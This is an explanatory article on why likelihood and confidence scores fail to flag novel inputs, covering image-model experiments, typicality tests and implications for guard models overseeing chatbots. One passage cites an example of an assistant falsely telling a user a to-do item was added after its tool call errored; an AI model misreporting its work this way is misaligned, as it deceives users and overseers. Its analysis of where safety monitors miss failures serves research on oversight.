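# Why model confidence fails to flag novel situations, and what that means for oversight

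## What counts as a novel input and how warning scores are measured

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. It matters because a trained model returns an output for almost anything. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs will put a photograph of an airplane into one of the two groups, and the answer will look like any other. Engineers therefore want a score with each answer that changes when the input is strange, so that someone can step in. They have long applied this idea to critical systems under the older name of novelty detection. *A review of novelty detection* (2014) explains that such systems produce plenty of records of normal operation but too few records of failure to model directly. Developers now want the same kind of warning from chatbots and from the models that supervise them.

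### Familiar and novel data

A model's training distribution is the source of its training examples, such as one hospital's scanner or ten years of news articles. A new scan from the same scanner is still in-distribution, even though the model wasn't trained on it. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) defines a distribution shift as a difference between training and use in the joint distribution P(X, Y), where X is the input and Y is the correct answer. When there is a shift, the new data are out-of-distribution, or novel.

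Sometimes only the inputs change, while the right answer to any given input stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In other cases the link between inputs and answers changes, most often because a new category appears, such as when a cat-and-dog classifier is given a picture of a fox.

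Text can also be novel in topic or style. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) gives the examples of a flight-booking dialogue system that receives a request for meal vouchers and a system built on news articles that has to read tweets. A new kind of failure is harder to spot. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that can issue commands to other software, for instance to add an item to a to-do list. These commands always succeed in the training conversations, but in use one of them returns an error and the assistant tells the user that the item is on the list. The error and the false report of success are novel, although the request and the wording of the reply are ordinary.

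Nobody can say exactly where familiar data end. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened a standard set of small photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. Any of those steps could count as the point where the data become novel. Guérin and colleagues argue that, strictly, only the training examples are indisputably in-distribution.

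The border between familiar and novel inputs is even vaguer for models trained on a large part of the internet. *OODBench* (2026) calls it ill-defined for models that combine images and text. Researchers who want a clean test therefore tend to use a small, controlled setting. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses a language model trained only on short stories by GPT-4, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and then adds typos to the stories, where they are certainly novel. As a result, much of the clearest evidence on novelty comes from models far smaller or more narrowly trained than the ones in public use.

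### Unfamiliar, wrong and harmful

A warning can mean that the input is unfamiliar, that the model's answer is wrong, or that its behaviour is harmful, and these meanings are easy to confuse.

Suppose developers train a chatbot almost entirely in English. A user asks in Swahili how to cook beans and gets a good recipe. The input is unfamiliar, but the answer is correct and harmless. Another user asks in English for the capital of Australia and gets "Sydney", a wrong but mostly harmless answer to a familiar question. A third asks in English how to make a nerve agent, in words the developers have seen hundreds of times, and gets correct instructions. The input is familiar and the answer is accurate but dangerous. A perfect novelty detector would flag only the question about beans.

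Feng and colleagues include the Swahili case in their benchmark, using 500 harmless machine-translated conversations to measure how often novelty detectors raise false alarms.

Guérin and colleagues tested how closely novelty matches classifier error. They simulated a perfect novelty detector, which rejected every image from a novel dataset and accepted every image from the familiar one, and counted how many of the classifier's errors it would stop. When the novel images belonged to classes the classifier had no label for, so that every answer to them was wrong, the median share was still below 93%, because the classifier also made errors on familiar images. When the novel images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, the detector missed more errors and also rejected many correct answers. One of their networks even misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it was trained on.

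The 93% probably makes novelty detection look better than it is, because the figure depends on how many novel images the test contains. Suppose a classifier is right on 93.7% of familiar images and one input in a hundred comes from an unknown class. The classifier then makes about six errors on familiar images for every one on a novel image, so a perfect novelty detector would stop roughly one error in seven.

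Safety engineers have begun to build the distinction into their designs. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, study software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They use separate monitors to check whether conditions such as weather and position are within the limits the engineers specified, whether the image resembles the training data, and whether the model is likely to be wrong about it.

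### Likelihood

A generative model learns to produce data like its training examples. Many such models can also assign a number, called the likelihood, to an input. For text, the likelihood is an ordinary probability. For images, it is usually a probability density, which can be greater than one. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) point out in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that a density yields a probability only when summed over a region of possible images. Training adjusts the model to give the training examples a high likelihood, so a low likelihood seems like a natural sign of novelty.

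Raw likelihoods are awkward to handle, since they multiply together thousands of factors. For images, researchers therefore report bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / D

where p(x) is the likelihood and D is the number of values in the input. Lower means more likely. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three values per pixel, so D is 3,072. If each value can take 256 levels, a model that treats all levels as equally probable scores 8 bits per dimension, and a model that has learned something about photographs scores lower. Small differences in this unit are enormous in the original one. An image that scores one bit per dimension lower than another is 2 to the power of 3,072 times as likely under the model.

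Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The usual measure of how surprising a text is to a model is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Surprising text has a high perplexity. If a model gives the three tokens of a text probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, their product is 1/64 and their geometric mean is 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that mean, 4, the same as if each token were picked at random from four equally likely options. Perplexity uses an average because every extra token lowers the probability of the whole text. Arora and colleagues tried the total probability of a sentence as a novelty score and found that it was highly sensitive to the sentence's length.

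### Confidence and calibration

Confidence is the probability a model gives to its own answer, whereas likelihood concerns the input. A classifier computes a raw score for each possible label, then converts the scores to probabilities using softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. Suppose the raw scores are 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for rabbit. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. The classifier answers "cat" with a confidence of 67%.

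The percentages depend only on the differences between raw scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 give the same percentages as 2, 1 and 0. The percentages also have to add up to 100, with no share set aside for "none of these", so a classifier shown an airplane still divides 100% among cat, dog and rabbit. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the split can be lopsided if the airplane has features that separate cats from dogs. For a chatbot, developers can compute confidence from the probabilities of its tokens or ask it to state its confidence as a percentage.

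A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches its accuracy on average, so that nine in ten of the answers it gives at 90% confidence are right. Calibration depends on the dataset as well as the model. Suppose a classifier labels 1,000 photographs of pets at 90% confidence and gets 900 right. If it then labels 100 photographs of airplanes at 90% confidence and gets all of them wrong, its accuracy at that confidence level drops to 900 out of 1,100, or 82%, even though the classifier itself hasn't changed.

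A calibration test that uses only pet photographs cannot show how confident a classifier will be when it sees an airplane. Two classifiers could agree on every pet photograph, and so get the same test result, even if one gives airplanes 50% confidence and the other 99%. A model's behavior on unfamiliar data therefore has to be tested separately.

### From a score to an alarm

The people running a detector turn its scores into decisions by choosing a threshold and flagging everything beyond it. The table uses nine invented inputs, scored so that higher means more novel. The four novel inputs score 4, 6, 7 and 9, and the five familiar ones score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8.

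| Flag scores of at least | Novel inputs flagged | Familiar inputs flagged | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |
| 6 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 9 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 25% | 0% |

Recall is the share of targets that the detector catches, and the false positive rate is the share of familiar or harmless cases that it flags. Lowering the threshold for flagging a case raises both.

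Researchers often want one figure that does not depend on the threshold, and they usually choose AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input scores above a randomly chosen familiar one. The nine inputs form twenty such pairs, and the novel input scores higher in sixteen of them, so the AUROC is 0.8. Random scores would give 0.5 on average, and a figure below 0.5 means that familiar inputs tend to score higher than novel ones.

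AUROC is useful for comparing detectors but can mislead people who operate them. The invented detector has a respectable AUROC of 0.8, yet an operator who can tolerate no false alarms would catch only one novel input in four. Feng and colleagues therefore fix the false positive rate, using a threshold that only 1% of familiar, safe conversations exceed, and report the recall at that threshold. Even at that rate, a million such conversations would produce ten thousand flags. Developers can choose the false positive rate because they have plenty of familiar data, but they cannot choose the recall because it depends on inputs nobody has collected yet.

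Recall also depends on whether a warning score is meant to catch novel inputs or errors. Arora and colleagues trained a classifier to tell positive from negative film reviews and then gave it reviews of local businesses. The classifier's confidence was poor at identifying which reviews came from the new source, with an AUROC of 0.575, while the perplexity of a language model trained on the film reviews reached 0.987. But the classifier was right on 94.4% of the business reviews, against 93.8% of the film reviews, so confidence had failed to detect the new source without missing any rise in the error rate.

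### What overseers do with a warning

Two kinds of model do much of the routine supervision of chatbots. A reward model learns from preference judgements, in which someone compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. It then scores new answers, and developers use the scores to train a chatbot or to select the best of several drafts. A safety classifier, or guard model, learns from conversations labelled "safe" or "unsafe" and then classifies new prompts and responses.

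Each of these has its own training distribution, usually much narrower than the chatbot's. Feng and colleagues argue that a guard model's general pretraining text may well have included deception or insecure code, but that the model learns which behaviour counts as unsafe from later, labelled examples. If the labels never covered a kind of failure, that failure is novel for the guard even if it appeared in the earlier text.

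A novelty score could help a human overseer here. If the score crosses the threshold, the system can abstain from answering, gather more information or ask a person. A monitoring system can also block the response or send the conversation to the developer for review. A false alarm would deny the user with the bean recipe a good answer, and Feng and colleagues suggest that developers add harmless oddities to the training data so that they are no longer novel. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of models that may decline to answer, describes one of the simplest detectors, which counts how many training examples lie close to a new input and rejects the input if there are few.

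The idea of using a learned density to detect novel inputs goes back to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994). Bishop was working on neural networks that monitor the flow of oil in pipelines carrying a mixture of fluids. Industrial users hesitated to adopt such networks because it was hard to show that they would stay reliable in routine use, and Bishop saw novel input as an important potential source of error. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using a Test for Typicality*, summarise the remedy as fitting a density model to the classifier's inputs and rejecting any new input whose density is too low. This is plausible because the classifier probably had too few examples in low-density regions to learn a dependable answer.

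Bishop's rule rejects an input only when its density is low, and accepts any input with a high density, however high. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) suggests that the rule's early success may have been a coincidence or a result of the small number of input features in Bishop's application. Photographs have thousands of values each. When Nalisnick and colleagues tried the idea on them in 2018, models trained on pictures of animals and vehicles gave a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to their own training data.

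## Image experiments in which unfamiliar data scored as more likely

Nalisnick and colleagues began their 2018 study expecting generative models to assign a lower likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. Their main training set was CIFAR-10, which contains 50,000 small colour photographs of things like dogs, horses and trucks. The unfamiliar images came from SVHN, a collection of house numbers photographed from the street, which people can easily tell apart from the CIFAR-10 images.

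The experiments used three kinds of model that estimate an image's likelihood in different ways. Glow turns the image into something like random noise through a series of reversible steps, which lets it compute an exact likelihood. PixelCNN predicts each pixel from the ones before it and multiplies the probabilities. A variational autoencoder compresses the image into a short code and rebuilds it, which gives only an approximate likelihood.

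All three models assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to the photographs they had trained on. The table gives Glow's figures for these two collections and for a second pair, FashionMNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothes) and MNIST (handwritten digits). Lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

| Glow trained on | Images scored | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, training images | 3.386 |
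| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, new images | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, training images | 2.902 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST, new images | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The model assigns higher likelihood to the unfamiliar house numbers than to new CIFAR-10 photographs, by 1.075 bits per dimension. Each image has 3,072 values, so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. That is a likelihood ratio of 2 to the power of 3,300, a number with almost a thousand digits. For clothes and digits, the gap is 1.125 bits per dimension over 784 values, or 882 bits per image.

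A few outliers could have distorted these averages, so Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the scores of all the images. The whole SVHN distribution was shifted towards higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10's. They saw the same shift for SVHN when they trained Glow on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces. When they trained Glow on ImageNet, whose photographs are much more varied, it scored SVHN far above ImageNet and CIFAR-10 slightly above it. With the model trained on CIFAR-10, a detector using Bishop's rule would have accepted the house numbers in SVHN and raised false alarms on familiar images of dogs and trucks.

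### Attempts to make the effect go away

The effect runs in only one direction. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN, CIFAR-10 photographs got a lower likelihood than house numbers, as a novelty detector needs. The models therefore do not assign images a higher likelihood simply because they are unfamiliar. Training on SVHN also raised the likelihood of new house numbers, which scored 2.057 bits per dimension under the SVHN model and 2.389 under the CIFAR-10 model (lower is better). The failure arises in comparing two kinds of image under one model, which is the only comparison that a detector with a likelihood threshold makes.

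Stopping the training early would not have prevented this, because images of house numbers scored as more likely than photographs at every point in training that Nalisnick and colleagues measured.

They then looked for a culprit inside Glow. Its log-likelihood is a sum of two terms:

log p(x) = log p(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|

Here z is the noise-like code that Glow computes from the image x. The first term is the density of that code. The second, the volume term, measures how much the transformation stretches or shrinks the space around x. The SVHN house numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the first term, as unfamiliar images should, but their volume term was high enough to give them a higher total. This suggested that the volume term was causing the problem. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore built a version of Glow in which the stretching is identical for every image, but the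 house numbers still had a higher total than the photographs.

An ensemble did no better than a single model. Averaging the likelihoods of five Glow models trained from different random starting points gave nearly identical results.

The most extreme scores came from images with no content. Under the CIFAR-10 model, where a lower score means a more likely image, a plain grey square with every pixel value set to 128 scored 0.589 bits per dimension, far lower than any of the photograph collections. Random noise scored 15.773. A likelihood threshold can therefore easily catch some novel inputs, but these are the messy ones, such as noise. Nalisnick and colleagues traced part of this pattern to how little the pixel values vary in the images scored as more likely.

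### Two independent observations

Two other groups found the same reversal at about the same time. In one of the studies, *WAIC, but Why?*, Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018) trained their own Glow models on CIFAR-10 and used low likelihood as the novelty score. The AUROC for house numbers was 0.075, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. Reversing the score would raise this to 0.925, but it would also lower the AUROC for random noise from 1 to 0. Reversing it therefore helps only if the user already knows what kind of novel data to expect.

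Choi and colleagues also used five models, but they took the mean log-likelihood and subtracted its variance across the five. This raised the AUROC on house numbers from 0.075 to 1.00. Averaging alone fails because all five models rate house numbers highly, but they disagree about how highly, and the variance measures that disagreement. Choi and colleagues said their success puzzled them, because a toy version with simple bell curves suggested that the method shouldn't work. On CIFAR-10 photographs flipped upside down, the method scored 0.504, no better than guessing.

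Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, found the reversal in PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, with an AUROC of 0.158 on house numbers. Their remedy was to show the model examples of what does not belong. They took the trained model and trained it briefly on CIFAR-10 photographs alongside outliers from a huge collection of small web images, from which they had removed anything that was also in CIFAR. The added penalty for each pair was

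max{0, n + NLL(familiar) − NLL(outlier)}

where NLL is the negative log-likelihood and n the number of pixels. The penalty disappears only once the outlier's negative log-likelihood is higher than the familiar image's by at least one unit per pixel.

| Novel images | AUROC before | AUROC after outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN house numbers | 0.158 | 0.758 |
| CIFAR-100 (similar photographs, other classes) | 0.524 | 0.685 |
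| Textures | 0.694 | 0.888 |
| Places365 (scenes) | 0.748 | 0.893 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The detection score for house numbers rose from below 0.5 to above it, but an operator would still have trouble using the improved model. At a threshold that catches 95% of the house numbers, it would also flag 86.9% of the familiar photographs, down from 98.8%.

The choice of outliers mattered more than their resemblance to the test images. In parallel experiments on classifiers, Hendrycks and colleagues found that a house-number classifier exposed to ordinary photographs got better at flagging emojis. Familiar images with added noise made poor outliers, because the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting other kinds of novel image. Exposing a CIFAR-100 classifier to CIFAR-10 alone, a narrow set of outliers, also hardly helped. Outlier exposure therefore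 depends on having large and varied unfamiliar data, which is easier to find for photographs than for, say, chatbot failures.

A third remedy changed the model instead of the data. Glow normally turns every image into noise from a single bell curve, although pictures of clothes fall into separate clusters. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, trained Glow on just the trousers and trainers from FashionMNIST and gave each class its own bell curve. The average negative log-likelihood of the MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680, so the model now scored them as less likely than the clothes. The same change had the same effect on a variational autoencoder. Training on trousers alone with a single bell curve did not have this effect, so narrower training data alone does not explain the gain. But someone has to sort the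 training images into clusters beforehand, and Kamoi and Kobayashi used small subsets because the full collections would have needed a great many clusters.

### Why the model never produces its most likely image

If Glow trained on CIFAR-10 rates a plain grey square as far more likely than any CIFAR-10 photograph, why does it generate images that look roughly like those photographs instead of grey squares?

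A likelihood belongs to one exact image, while the chance of generating a certain kind of image also depends on how many images of that kind there are. Similarly, a darts player's throws may land more densely in the bullseye than anywhere else on the board, yet most of them miss it because it is so small. With thousands of dimensions instead of two, this effect is much stronger.

Choi and colleagues give the example of a bell curve in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit. The density is highest at the centre, where every value is zero. In a random sample, each of the 784 values differs a little from zero, and together these differences almost always put the sample about √784 = 28 units from the centre. The density at the centre is e^392 (roughly 10^170) times the density at that distance. But practically no samples land near the centre, because the region around it has so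 little volume compared with the shell 28 units out. Information theorists call the region where samples land the typical set.

Good samples are therefore no evidence that a model can detect unfamiliar data. A model can generate convincing images of dogs and trucks, never generate a house number, and still assign a higher likelihood to images of house numbers than to images of dogs and trucks.

### What a pair of datasets can and cannot show

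One clear reversal is enough to refute the claim that novel inputs reliably get a low likelihood, and the CIFAR-10 and SVHN pair has produced one repeatedly. This doesn't show how often a likelihood detector would fail in use, because researchers choose the pairs and the results vary widely with the choice. In tests by Choi and colleagues, the same type of Glow model scored 0.075 on house numbers, 0.756 on celebrity faces, 0.938 on shrunken ImageNet photographs and 1.00 on noise. An average over such results mostly reflects which datasets the researchers chose.

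A theoretical result helps explain this range of results. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, proved that a threshold on the density of familiar data gives the best possible AUROC if novel inputs are spread evenly over the whole space. Uniform random noise fits that assumption, and the 2018 detectors identified it perfectly. House numbers don't fit it, because they cluster in a small region of smooth, simple images. An overseer has no grounds for assuming that novel inputs in practice will be evenly spread.

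The datasets in a pair also differ in several ways at once. House numbers differ from photographs of animals in subject, smoothness, contrast and fine texture, so we can't tell from the comparison alone which of these changed the likelihood. In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) distinguish changes in what an image shows from changes in how the camera recorded it. They note that most research has tested the first kind, and they study the second with CIFAR-10-C, a set of degraded CIFAR-10 photographs.

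*Deep Networks Favor Simple Data* (Lu, Hao and Chen, 2026) repeated the original 2018 test with Glow and got the usual reversal, with unfamiliar house numbers scoring as more likely than CIFAR-10 photographs. The researchers then added noise to the house numbers, so faint that the overall pixel variance rose only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, and the house numbers scored below the photographs. The noise had removed the smooth surfaces that raised their scores, but the images still showed house numbers and were just as unfamiliar to the model. The 2018 result is therefore at least as much about fine pixel texture as about unfamiliar subjects.

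### Newer image models

Diffusion models, the most popular successors to Glow and PixelCNN, generate images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, trained one on CIFAR-10 and found that it also gave SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images. *Likelihood Training of Cascaded Diffusion Models via Hierarchical Volume-preserving Maps*, a 2025 paper on a related design, describes likelihood models as "surprisingly brittle" at detecting unfamiliar data and scores images by their typicality instead.

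Lu and colleagues looked for the same pattern within a single dataset. They ranked the CIFAR-10 test photographs by the likelihood that each of several models assigned them, then compared these rankings with each photograph's JPEG file size, a rough measure of its complexity. The rank correlation between high likelihood and small file size (1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation) was 0.90 for PixelCNN++, 0.76 for a diffusion model and 0.73 for iGPT, which predicts pixels the way a language model predicts words.

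The researchers then tried to remove the preference for simple images through training. They trained new models on only one photograph, a very busy image that the original models had rated the least likely in the training set. The new iGPT ranked the test photographs almost exactly as the fully trained one did, with a correlation of at least 0.94. For Glow, the correlation was at least 0.84. Both models still assigned higher likelihoods to simple images, even though they had not been trained on any. PixelCNN++ was an exception, with a correlation of 0.13, and seemed to assign higher likelihoods to images that resembled its single training example. When trained on the busiest tenth of the training set instead, all three models came close to their original rankings.

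Lu and colleagues also derived densities from I-JEPA and DINOv2, two networks that describe images rather than generate them. I-JEPA fitted the pattern, while DINOv2 fitted it on larger ImageNet photographs but not on CIFAR-10. The researchers suspect the exception came from enlarging the tiny CIFAR-10 images to fit the network, which is plausible but untested.

The evidence is weaker for rectified flow, the technique behind recent image generators such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX. Rao and Moyer (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow*, trained such a model on CIFAR-10 and found that, among photographs it had not seen, it assigned higher likelihoods to simple ones than to complex ones. They did not score images from another dataset, so the result shows the bias toward simple images that usually accompanies the reversal, but not the reversal itself.

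The most promising change is to measure the likelihood of an image's representation, the vector of activations it produces inside a separate network, instead of the likelihood of its pixels. When Ding and colleagues trained the diffusion model on such representations, house numbers got a lower likelihood than CIFAR-10 photographs. In a larger test with ImageNet as the familiar data, representations from DINOv2 gave an average AUROC of 0.932 over four novel collections. The result depended heavily on the network, however. With representations from MAE, the average was only 0.638, and for the nature photographs of iNaturalist it was 0.414, which means that the novel images again tended to score as more likely than the familiar ones. Closely related collections also remain hard to tell apart. Järve and colleagues used a similar method and reached an AUROC of 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the familiar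 data and CIFAR-100 as the novel data, but only 0.731 the other way round.

Flows still often give novel inputs unexpectedly high likelihoods, as Kim (2026) notes in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*. Kim's correction compares each input with a stored bank of familiar examples and distorts the input more strongly the less it resembles them, which lowers its likelihood. With this correction, familiar inputs scored as more likely than novel ones even when the flow received only noise in place of the image, so the information about novelty must have come from the comparison with the stored examples.

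## The typicality explanation, its test and the estimation-error reply

One explanation for the reversal in the image experiments is that an input's likelihood is the wrong thing to measure, because a model's most likely images are not the ones it usually produces. The same effect is easy to calculate for a biased coin.

### From a biased coin to the typical set

Suppose a coin lands heads 90% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is 100 heads, yet its probability is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about one in 37,650. Any particular sequence with exactly ten tails is less probable by a factor of 9 to the power of 10, or about 3.5 billion. But there are about 17 trillion such sequences, and together they have a 13% chance of occurring.

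Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, gave this idea a formal definition in 1948. The entropy H of a source is the average value of −log p, where p is the probability of an outcome. For this coin it is 0.469 bits per toss. The typical set contains every sequence of N independent draws that satisfies

| −(1/N) log p(x₁, …, x_N) − H | ≤ ε

where ε is a small margin that the user chooses. With a margin of 0.2 bits, the typical set of the coin consists of all sequences with between 4 and 16 tails, which cover 97% of runs. A run of 100 heads scores 0.152 bits per toss, too far below the entropy to be included. As the number of tosses grows, the share of runs inside the typical set approaches 100%, however small the margin.

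For a bell curve in d dimensions, the definition also identifies the shell where samples land. If each value has a standard deviation of 1, the log-density at distance r from the centre is a constant minus r²/2. The average of r² is d, so the gap between an input's −log p and the entropy is ½|d − r²|. An input is therefore typical when r is close to √d. For a colour image with 3,072 values, √d is about 55, and nearly all samples lie between 53 and 58 units from the centre.

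Photographs fit this account less well, because the coin's guarantee depends on many independent tosses, and neighbouring pixels depend heavily on each other. In *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) knew of such guarantees only for special families of distributions, none of which describes natural images. Whether the likelihoods of photographs cluster tightly around their average therefore has to be measured.

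### The test and its results

In *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues conjectured that images of house numbers lie in a region of high density but outside the model's typical set. They proposed rejecting inputs whose likelihood is too far from the average in either direction, whereas Bishop's rule rejects only inputs with low likelihood.

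Their test starts with an estimate of the model's entropy, because nobody can calculate the exact value for a large neural network. They estimated it by averaging −log p over the training images. Averaging over images generated by the model would follow the definition more closely, but this worked better in only one of the settings they tried.

The test then takes a batch of M new inputs and computes

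gap = | (1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − estimated entropy |

To decide how large a gap is suspicious, the researchers set aside 5,000 familiar images and drew 50 batches of size M from them, allowing repeats (a method called the bootstrap). They computed the gap for each batch and set the threshold at the 99th percentile. The test flags any new batch whose gap exceeds the threshold, so it should let through about 99% of familiar batches.

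The table gives the share of novel batches that the test flagged. NotMNIST is a collection of letters in many typefaces.

| Model and training images | Novel images | Batches of 2 | Batches of 10 | Batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
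| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |

The false alarm rate was about 1% for Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and 3% to 5% for PixelCNN. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the pair that started the discussion, the test does much better than a likelihood threshold.

It is less clear that the geometry of the typical set explains the test's success. An ordinary t-test, which checks whether two averages differ, flagged 44% of the two-image SVHN batches and all the larger ones. Nalisnick and colleagues also tested the shell idea more directly, by measuring how far Glow's noise-like code for each image lies from the sphere of radius √d. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, this flagged only 9% of SVHN batches of two and 35% of batches of 25, possibly because Glow doesn't turn images into perfectly bell-shaped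 noise. The results therefore support looking for unusually high or low average likelihoods more than they support the shell idea.

### Why batches succeed where single inputs do not

An invented example shows why testing images in batches helps. Suppose familiar images average 3.5 bits per dimension with a standard deviation of 0.6, while novel ones average 2.4 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and both follow bell curves. To keep false alarms at 1%, a test on single images can flag only those more than 1.55 bits per dimension from the familiar average. It would catch about 7% of the novel images, even though the two averages are far apart.

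Averaging over a batch cancels much of the variation between images, so the standard deviation of the average shrinks with the square root of the batch size. For batches of two, the threshold falls to 1.09 and the test catches about half the novel batches. For batches of ten, it falls to 0.49 and the test catches practically all of them.

Testing in batches works only if the whole batch comes from the same novel source. One novel image in a batch of ten moves the average by just 0.11, far below the threshold. Batches might suit an operator watching live traffic for a general change, but a chatbot that receives one strange request among thousands of ordinary ones needs a test that can flag that single request.

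Larger batches don't help much when the average likelihoods nearly coincide. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of CIFAR-100 batches even when each contained 150 images. With Glow trained on celebrity faces, the average likelihood of the CIFAR photographs was closer to the training average than that of new faces, so any threshold that flagged the photographs would also have flagged the faces.

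The typicality test missed the NotMNIST letters for the same reason, because PixelCNN gave them almost the same spread of likelihoods as clothes. But a test that takes more computation, which compared how the likelihood would respond to small changes in each pixel, flagged 36% of the two-image batches and all the larger ones. PixelCNN had therefore learned something that separates letters from clothes, but the likelihood alone does not show it.

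*The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) tests typicality on single images with a modern flow model. The table compares typicality's AUROC with that of a simple threshold on low likelihood.

| Trained on | Novel images | Low likelihood | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 |
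| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 |

Typicality detects novel images much better than likelihood where likelihood fails badly, but slightly worse elsewhere. Its score of 0.421 for faces is worse than guessing. CIFAR-10 photographs vary so much that their likelihoods are widely spread. The faces' likelihoods fall in a narrower range near the middle, so the novel images look more typical than the familiar ones. In the comparison with SVHN, the typicality score rated CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds as the most novel.

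### No test works against every kind of novelty

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) reject the typicality explanation in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They first show that for any detector that judges one input at a time, even one with perfect knowledge of the familiar data, there are novel sources on which it does no better than guessing.

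The proof works because a test reduces each input to a single number, its score. Many inputs share a score, so one can construct a new source by moving probability among them. The new source differs from the familiar one, but its scores have the same distribution. The test therefore flags novel and familiar inputs at the same rate at every threshold, giving an AUROC of 0.5.

For example, a machine could toss the biased coin 100 times, count the tails and report a sequence with all the tails at the beginning. A person would soon notice the pattern. But each reported sequence has the same probability under the coin model as the run it came from, so neither a likelihood threshold nor a typicality test can distinguish the machine from the coin, even with larger batches. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the same point with a two-dimensional bell curve, moving every sample onto a diagonal line while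 keeping its distance from the centre. Wang and colleagues give a high-dimensional case, in which a source picks two numbers whose squares add up to 2 and repeats them until the vector is full. The resulting vector is completely repetitive but lies exactly on the typical shell.

Detectors can still be useful despite this result, since a test that fails on the tails-first machine may catch every fault that actually occurs. But the result does mean that a claim to detect novelty in general is empty. Developers have to name the kinds of novelty they care about before anyone can judge a detector, and that is hard to do when an overseer is worried about unknown failures.

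### What overlapping supports imply

The support of a source is the set of inputs that it can produce. The typicality explanation assumes that house numbers truly have a high density under the source of CIFAR-10 photographs. If so, they lie within its support, and the two sources overlap. Zhang and colleagues draw two consequences from this that they consider implausible.

First, perfect detection becomes impossible. A perfect test would have to accept every input that the familiar source can produce. The novel source sometimes produces the same inputs, so the test would also accept some novel inputs.

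A defender of typicality can answer that the unavoidable error may be too small to matter. Suppose familiar inputs follow the bell curve in 3,072 dimensions and novel inputs all lie within ten units of its centre. The supports overlap because the bell curve can produce a point anywhere. But a test that rejects everything within 50 units of the centre would catch every novel input and reject fewer than one familiar input in a trillion.

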